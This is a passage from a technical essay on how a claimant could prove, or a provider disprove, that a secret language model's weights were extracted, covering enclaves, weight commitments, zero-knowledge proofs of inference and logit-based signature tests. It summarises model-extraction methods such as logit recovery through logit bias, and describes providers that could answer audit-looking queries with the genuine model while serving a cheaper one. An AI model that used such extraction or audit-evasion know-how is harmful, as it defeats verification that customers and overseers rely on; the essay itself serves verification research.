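Enclaves give limited protection against someone who can take the hardware apart. *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's documentation for its enclave service, treats attacks that probe the chip or measure its power use as out of scope. If the claimant hosted the enclave, such an attack could expose the provider's weights. A provider hosting the enclave would gain nothing from reading the claimant's copy, but it could try to steal the signing key and forge a result. A neutral host is therefore safer for both.

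An enclave, unlike a two-party computation, can produce a signed result that convinces third parties. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting such results in a public registry. But the attestation covers the program, not necessarily the files each side loads. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that enclaves let auditors know they are testing the correct weights. In an extraction case, this is true only if the program also checks the weights against a commitment the provider published earlier.

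### Refusal and false denial

The provider can block every one of these methods except the proof for an exact copy, and even that requires the provider to have published a hash. It may refuse because confirming the claim would be embarrassing, or for better reasons, such as the risk that repeated answers would leak information. Refusal is weak evidence either way, because a provider might ignore true and false claims alike. It would be stronger evidence if the provider had promised in advance to answer any claim that met a stated standard, such as a successful demonstration on an open model of similar design.

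A claimant who is refused can also wait. *Safety cases we can check together*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that laboratories place an identical copy of each model in escrow and release it on a schedule, for example once public models are ahead of it on every risk the laboratory tracks. After the release, the claimant could open their old commitment, and anyone could compare the two sets of weights. Until then, the claimant would have to keep the extracted file and its salt safe, perhaps for years, which conflicts with the good practice of deleting the file.

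A provider might also falsely deny a match. If it has already committed to its weights, readers can ask it to prove the denial. This is a little harder than proving a match, because the provider has to rule out every possible $\mathbf{G}$. Suppose the real layer has the single column (3, 4), and the claimant's has the column (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 0) by 3 leaves an error of (0, 4). This error is perpendicular to (1, 0), so every other multiple leaves an error longer than 4. In the same way, the provider can prove that its best alignment leaves errors that are perpendicular to all the claimant's columns, apart from rounding, and larger than the threshold. If a provider could prove its denial but only issues a press statement, readers have some reason to doubt it.

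### Committing to the wrong weights

The proof works only if the provider commits to its weights before receiving the claim. Otherwise, the provider could commit to an unrelated matrix and correctly prove that the claimant's copy is far from it. A provider working with a dishonest claimant could also commit to weights close to the claimant's and appear to confirm an extraction that never happened.

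In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a related dispute, in which a model's owner accuses someone of using a stolen copy. They require the accuser to have a dated commitment, which must be older than the suspect's if the suspect has one. They note that most earlier schemes did not mention dates.

Even with dates, false accusations succeeded against all five schemes tested, in one case against the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service. Those schemes compare how models respond to test inputs that the accuser chose in advance, and the accuser can design inputs that fool unrelated models in the same way. An early date therefore doesn't prevent false accusations if the criterion for a match is weak, though this trick does not work when the test compares millions of weights directly.

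The provider should also publish only one commitment for each named version of a model, so that it can't later choose between several. It should publish a new commitment whenever the weights change.

A provider can still make an early commitment to a model that no customer uses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could save money by secretly answering most queries with a cheaper model and sending queries that look like an audit to the genuine one. Outsiders may not notice. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their 8-bit versions, the classifiers were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing.

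An 8-bit version is still close to the original, so a sensible threshold could allow for the difference. Substituting another model would be more harmful. A claimant might correctly extract the model behind the API, and the provider could then prove that the result is far from the committed weights. That proof would be valid but would wrongly imply that the extraction had failed, so readers also need evidence that the committed weights produce the API's answers.

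### Who publishes commitments in 2026

No major provider appears to publish commitments to the weights of its secret models, and several don't disclose the models' basic properties. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. According to *Safety cases we can check together*, leading models carry no identifying hash, so a model with the same name may be different from one day to the next.

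Anthropic has come closest to promising proof of which weights it uses to serve customers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, quotes the company's public promise to develop a "prototype of provable inference" that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. The prototype might not cover the models that customers use.

Commitments are already used for open models. According to FrasiertheLion, a commenter on Hacker News, the hosting company Tinfoil records a fingerprint of a model's weights and software in a public log. The customer's program then compares that fingerprint with the enclave's attestation. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Argentina helped develop CommitLLM, which lets customers check that a hosting company ran the open model it advertised. With either system, a service can tie its answers to committed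 weights. However, proving possession of an open model's weights is pointless because anyone can download them.

For secret models, the proposed methods require more of the provider. Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which the provider publishes a hash of its weights and attaches a proof to every answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires proofs for only a small random sample of requests. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) requires the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal activity before learning what the verifier will check. Otherwise, the provider could serve customers from one model and answer the check from another.

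Signing the answers would be much easier. meawoppl (2026), in *Sign Your Outputs*, argues that signing would be trivial for AI laboratories because they control the servers, and that it would stop them from denying what a model had produced. Signed answers would help a claimant show that the extracted weights came from the API. But an ordinary signature shows only that the company sent the answer, not which model produced it. Sharif, in a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signing each answer together with the model's identity and linking it through a chain of hashes to the weights and training data. Even then, readers would have to trust the company to name the right model.

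For extraction claims, the provider should commit to each matrix separately, with its own salt. With one hash of the whole file, it would have to process the entire model to prove something about the last layer. The commitments should also be of a type that works efficiently with proofs about arithmetic. The provider could then disprove false claims of extraction without showing anyone its weights.

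## Testing a committed copy against the public interface

A claimant can gather evidence even if the provider never publishes a commitment, because the API's answers depend on the secret weights. A claimant with a complete copy can predict those answers, and one with only the last layer can predict a pattern in them. Checking either prediction requires no cooperation from the provider as long as the API stays open. However, the answers determine the weights only up to symmetry, so passing shows only that the copy behaves like the model. To show that the weights themselves match, the claimant would need the provider's weights or a commitment to them.

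### Committing before anyone knows the prompts

A live demonstration would prove very little. A claimant could put a chat page online, say that it runs on the recovered weights, and secretly forward every question to the provider's API. This trick is known as relaying. A claimant could also collect the API's answers to 1,000 test prompts and then train an open model to repeat them. The following order prevents both:

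1. The claimant publishes a salted commitment to the copy, together with the program that will run it, the name of the model version and the tolerance.
2. At a time announced in advance, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, determines the test prompts.
3. Observers send the prompts to the API and record the answers.
4. The claimant gives a zero-knowledge proof that the program, run on the committed copy and the prompts, produces those answers within the tolerance.

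A claimant cannot pass the test by relaying questions to the API, because the proof covers a fixed calculation that cannot contact it. Nor could the claimant have trained the copy on the API's answers, which did not exist when the claimant committed to the copy. Readers still need to check that the program's only hidden inputs are the copy and its salt, since a claimant could use another hidden input to supply the API's answers.

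The prompts also have to be long enough that a claimant can't collect the answers in advance. If each were a single token, a claimant could query all 100,000 or so and commit to a table of the answers. Ten random tokens give about $10^{50}$ possible prompts, far too many for a table. Each claimant should get only one attempt, or at least report every attempt, because an imitation that usually fails may pass if tried enough times.

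### Recording the API's answers

A claimant's own log of the answers is weak evidence because both ends of an ordinary encrypted web connection hold the same keys, so the claimant could invent a record that looks genuine. A notary can prevent this by taking part in the connection and holding a share of the keys, but readers must then trust that the notary and the claimant are not colluding. Since the prompts are public, it is simpler for several unconnected observers to send them and publish the answers. Skeptical readers can also send them until the provider retires the model.

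Signed answers would be better still. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt is the provider's own statement, and customers want to detect cheating by the provider. That is a serious problem for a customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model. It matters less here, because the test mainly needs evidence of what the provider's server sent.

If the prompts are public, the provider could also recognise them and answer from a different model to discredit the claimant. Observers can make this harder by sending the prompts immediately, from ordinary accounts and mixed with other requests. They could instead choose the prompts in secret, record the provider's answers, and publish a salted hash of both before the claimant commits. The provider would then have no published prompts to recognise, but readers would have to trust that no observer had shown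 the claimant the answers.

Even a perfect copy of the weights can fail this test. Song points out that providers add hidden prompts and that models may reason in text the customer never sees, so a claimant who lacks the hidden prompt will get different answers from the same weights. The test therefore works best on an API that only continues the customer's text. The API may also give different answers to the same prompt. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), floating-point results change with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions, and one changed token alters every later one. It is safer to compare only the first token of each answer, with the API set to return the most likely token.

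### A tolerance wide enough for an honest copy

The proof itself adds errors because the claimant has to convert the copy to whole numbers, which slightly changes its behavior. When Solberg did this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version chose a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions. Solberg reports smaller differences for FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, whose integer model differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

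Suppose a claimant uses FlashProve and an honest copy, once converted, matches the API on 90.6% of prompts, the worse of these two results. With 1,000 prompts, the copy would match about 906 answers, give or take 9, so it would clear a pass mark of 880 more than 99% of the time. An imitation that agrees with the API on 80% of prompts would almost never pass. One that agrees on 85% would pass once in a few hundred attempts, which is why the number of attempts matters. But an imitation that agrees on 90% would pass about 98% of the time. More prompts would not solve this, because the imitation and the converted copy agree with the API almost equally often.

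Whether a distilled model could reach 90% depends on the models and the prompts. Any two good language models agree on easy tokens, such as the one after "The capital of France is". Before the test, someone should measure how often the most similar public models agree with the API, and set the pass mark well above the highest rate. Unusual prompts also help distinguish a copied model from a distilled one, as unusual inputs do with small networks.

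Comparing log probabilities instead of tokens would normally be a much stricter test, but rounding in the proof removes much of the benefit. Solberg found that, on multiple-choice questions, the integer versions of three models had errors of 1.8 to 2.3 in the log-probability gap between the two leading answers, which changes the ratio of those answers' probabilities by a factor of 6 to 10. A tolerance wide enough to allow such errors would also let many imitations pass.

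### What a proof of inference costs

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. In this test, the claimant, rather than the provider, would be the prover. The table gives figures that Solberg and Song reported for five systems. FlashProve-Next is Song's own system, not Anthropic's.

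| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per inference | GPU | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds | CPU | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second | one H100 GPU | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | no |
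| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for a sampled proof | one RTX 6000D GPU | intended, but the security proof is incomplete |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's total size suggests. By default, FlashProve reads a window of 1,024 tokens and proves the most likely next token, which is what the test requires. At 111 tokens per second, 1,000 such prompts would take about two and a half hours on one H100, an expensive but widely used GPU. The test is therefore practical for a model of this kind, although the claimant would also need about 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a version of the program for the model's architecture.

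The practical difficulty is having a copy to test. At present the full test would suit only someone holding a leaked or stolen file.

Sable proves more than FlashProve, including every token of a reply and the random choices made in sampling. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so a responsible claimant could not publish the proofs.

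Estimates of the slowdown from proving vary greatly. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times, compared with running the integer model without a proof, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 comparison of published systems, gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, with 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of proving per token. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks of 10,000 times or more. These figures come from different models, hardware and baselines, and some are projections. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs of whole transformer blocks only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to GPT-2's 768.

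Xue and colleagues also cut proving time by a third on average by removing checks that other checks already imply. This has to be done carefully, because a program that lacks a necessary check will accept forged answers, as Google's first program for quantum circuits did.

Most such proofs reveal the model's architecture, which a claimant may have agreed to keep secret. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, commit to the architecture as well and prove that it is valid. On VGG16, an image classifier, their method took only 30% longer than the best earlier one. Their system handles convolutional networks. Methods for hiding the architecture of language models are less advanced, and Song's proofs for ordinary language models still disclose the models' rough dimensions.

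### Checking only a sample of the calculation

Some systems save time by checking randomly chosen steps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover first commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks a random output, checks its value against the neurons that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of the minutes a complete proof takes. But the prover has to show the weights along the path, so each check reveals a small part of the model.

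*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of layers and extends the idea to Llama-2-70B, though with only one run at that size. Song's system samples small blocks of the calculation and compares each with the output of the provider's ordinary floating-point software, allowing for the rounding in that one operation. Errors do not build up from block to block, so the model does not need a full integer version.

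Song's settings show how many samples a public proof needs. If at least half of the calculation is false, one random sample misses the problem with probability at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most $2^{-105}$. A cheat who can redraw the samples $2^{64}$ times succeeds with probability at most

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

Song draws 105 samples from each of three groups of steps, for a total of 315. If the random numbers come from an outside source and a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, 153 samples are enough.

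These guarantees suit customers better than skeptics of an extraction claim. A provider that wants to save money has to skip a large part of the calculation, so Song's system tolerates errors in just under half of it and does not try to catch small changes made after the full calculation. But a dishonest claimant needs only a small change, and could run an imitation correctly through most of its layers, altering one layer's result to produce the API's token.

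Repeating the test makes this much harder. Suppose an imitation with 80 layers matches 820 of 1,000 answers and needs 880. The claimant must fake 60 answers, altering one layer each time. If the proof fully checks 10 random layers for each prompt, each fake escapes with probability 7/8, and all 60 escape with probability

$$(7/8)^{60} \approx 0.0003.$$

Sampled proofs could therefore work for an extraction claim, as long as they hide the weights and a new sample of layers is drawn for each prompt after the claimant has committed to the calculation.

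### Testing a stolen last layer

A claimant with only the last layer cannot answer prompts, but can use the pattern that made the extraction possible. Every logit vector from the API lies in the column space of $\mathbf{W}$, the space that its columns span. Nobody appears to have published a proof of possession based on this, but the parts are all available. The claimant commits to the extracted matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$, the public randomness determines the prompts, and observers record a full logit vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ for each. The claimant then proves, for every vector, that

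$$\text{there is an } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } \|\tilde{\mathbf{W}}\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\ell}\| \le \varepsilon\,\|\boldsymbol{\ell}\|.$$

The logits are public, while $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ stay hidden. In the toy model, the extracted columns were (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2). A new output of (2, 5, 7) fits them exactly because it equals −3 times the first column plus 5 times the second. If the claimant had guessed (0, 1, 0) as the second column, the best fit would be (4.5, 5, 4.5), and the error vector would be 40% as long as the output vector.

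For a matrix of ada's shape, the gap is much wider. Random columns would leave about 99% of each new vector unexplained, by the same calculation as for the 2024 comparison. An extraction as accurate as the one OpenAI confirmed would leave roughly 2.5% unexplained, if ada's weights are typically about $2 \cdot 10^{-2}$ and its hidden vectors are spread about equally across all directions. A tolerance of 5% would easily separate the two.

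A claimant could do better than random columns by using a single column containing the average of a few API answers. Common tokens get high logits almost everywhere, so this column could explain part of every vector. The observers should subtract this average first, and measure how well the last layers of public models with the same vocabulary fit. A claimant with only 1,000 of ada's 1,024 directions would leave about 15% of a typical vector unexplained if the model used all directions equally, but less if the missing ones were weak.

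The claimant must commit before anyone chooses the prompts, or they could use the recorded vectors as columns. The rules must also limit the number of columns, as in a closeness proof. And the observers must not publish too many vectors. Any 1,024 independent logit vectors from ada reveal its last layer up to $\mathbf{G}$, so publishing the vectors from a test with thousands of prompts would reveal the secret the claimant is protecting. Twenty vectors would reveal only 20 of the 1,024 directions, and a claimant who committed random columns would still have no realistic chance of passing.

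Collecting those 20 vectors would take about 250,000 queries at four logits per query, the rate Carlini and colleagues achieved in 2024. The proof would take fairly little computation. The claimant could combine all 50,257 logits with random multipliers and check the 20 vectors together in a little over 50 million steps, about half as many as it takes to check the matrix product in a closeness proof.

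Passing the test shows that the claimant already held the column space of the last layer when they committed. OpenAI confirmed the same thing in 2024, but with this test readers would not have to trust the provider. A distilled imitation with its own last layer should fail. The test doesn't cover earlier layers or show how the claimant got this one.

The test also depends on full logits, which most APIs no longer reveal. The 20 highest log probabilities are useless here, because almost any matrix with 20 or more columns can match 20 numbers exactly. The observers need more logits per vector than the model's width. If an API hides log probabilities but offers a logit bias, they can still recover the logits. Carlini and colleagues showed that raising a token's bias until it becomes the most likely recovers each logit in about 3.7 queries. The test cannot be run on an API that returns only text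 and offers no bias.

### Testing with token rankings

An API might reveal the order in which a model ranks tokens without revealing their probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order is also informative. Suppose a model has a width of one and its three logits are always $x$, $2x$ and $3x$. It can rank its tokens in only two of the six orders, ascending or descending. With a random matrix for seven tokens and a width of three, the model can produce 352 of the 5,040 orders, and this share shrinks extremely fast as models grow.

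The test was proposed for checking a leaked file. An investigator collects a few rankings from the API and checks whether the file's last layer could have produced them. If it could not, the file is not an exact copy. If it could, whoever leaked the file must have had access to the real weights, because finding another matrix with the same possible rankings is NP-hard. If Mistral's API had given rankings, the test could have shown in early 2024 whether miqu's last layer matched Mistral Medium's. Each check took two to three minutes for Olmo 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

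The test is far too sensitive to use on extracted weights. Finlayson and colleagues tested 100 full rankings on a small Pythia model, and none was still possible after a single training step that changed no weight by more than $1.22 \cdot 10^{-4}$. The average error in ada's extracted layer was four times that maximum change. The researchers also used rankings to extract an approximate last layer from the same Pythia model, but their best copy failed the test. It matched the order of only the first 360 to 390 tokens, fewer than an ordinary later version of the model did.

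### False dimensions

An API's answers can also mislead about the weights behind them. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence in which the provider adds columns perpendicular to the real ones to the last layer and feeds them random noise. The noise is too weak to change the model's predictions noticeably but strong enough to look like real structure. They used it to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

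The toy model's outputs all lie in a plane, and (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to that plane. If the provider adds 0.01 times this vector to the output (1, 2, 3), the customer sees (1.01, 2.01, 2.99). If the provider adds a different random multiple of the vector each time, the outputs span all three dimensions, and an observer concludes that the width is three.

Against this defence, a claimant could extract 1,024 columns from GPT-2 Small and pass the column-space test, but report the wrong width. A thief with the 768 real columns would know the right width but could fail a very strict test, because those columns do not explain the noise. Comparing the claimant's 1,024 columns with the real weights would still reveal the extraction, since the 768 real columns lie within the space they span, so the defence protects the width better than the layer.

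### Points on a secret ellipse

The ellipsoid that contains a model's logits offers a stricter test than the column space. Finlayson and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, call it an ellipse and treat it as the model's signature. If the toy model, like most language models, rescaled its hidden vectors to a fixed length, say $\sqrt{2}$, its logits would be $(a, b, a+b)$ with

$$a^2 + b^2 = 2.$$

The outputs (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) lie on the ellipse, but (1, 2, 3) does not, although it is in the right plane. Someone who knows only the plane can make new points in it by averaging old ones. The average of the two valid outputs is (1, 0, 1), which fails the test because it lies inside the ellipse.

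A verifier who knows the ellipse can check an output by reversing the last layer and measuring the length of the resulting vector. Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, against each model's ellipse. Before each comparison, they moved the outputs into the other model's column space, so that the models could be distinguished only by their ellipses. The right model always gave the smallest error, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its previous saved version.

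Recovering the ellipse from answers is much harder than recovering the column space. For a width $d$, the ellipse has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown numbers, and each full logit vector provides one equation. A width of 512 requires 131,840 vectors and a width of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million, whereas the column space requires only about $d$ vectors. Known methods for fitting the ellipse are also far too slow for large models.

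Because of this difficulty, a claimant who knows the ellipse could also prove possession by publishing a few new points on it. This would show knowledge of the last layer up to a rotation while revealing little of it. For a width of 1,024, the ellipse has over 525,000 unknown numbers, and 20 points give only 20 equations. When too few points are known, many different ellipses pass through all of them, so in the worst case they don't determine even one new point.

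A claimant could save an ordinary API output and present it as a new point. Finlayson and colleagues discuss this weakness in a different setting, where someone fakes a whole reply by stringing saved outputs together. They suggest keeping a database of everything the provider has sent, which would be expensive. For a proof of possession, a direction could instead be chosen with public randomness, and the claimant would have to give the point on the ellipse in that direction. In the toy model, the point for direction (1, 2, 3) is about (0.63, 1.26, 1.90). A collection of saved outputs would almost never contain it.

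The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the points, because the ellipse is secret. Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to a secret key shared by the sender and the verifier of a message, and imagine a law requiring providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. Without such a party, the claimant would again depend on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues also leave open whether a faster method can produce new points without first finding the ellipse. If one exists, a valid point would not prove that the claimant has the layer.

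A claimant who has the ellipse can avoid relying on a third party by committing to it and proving in zero knowledge that fresh API outputs lie on it. This would be a stricter version of the column-space test and would also need full logits.
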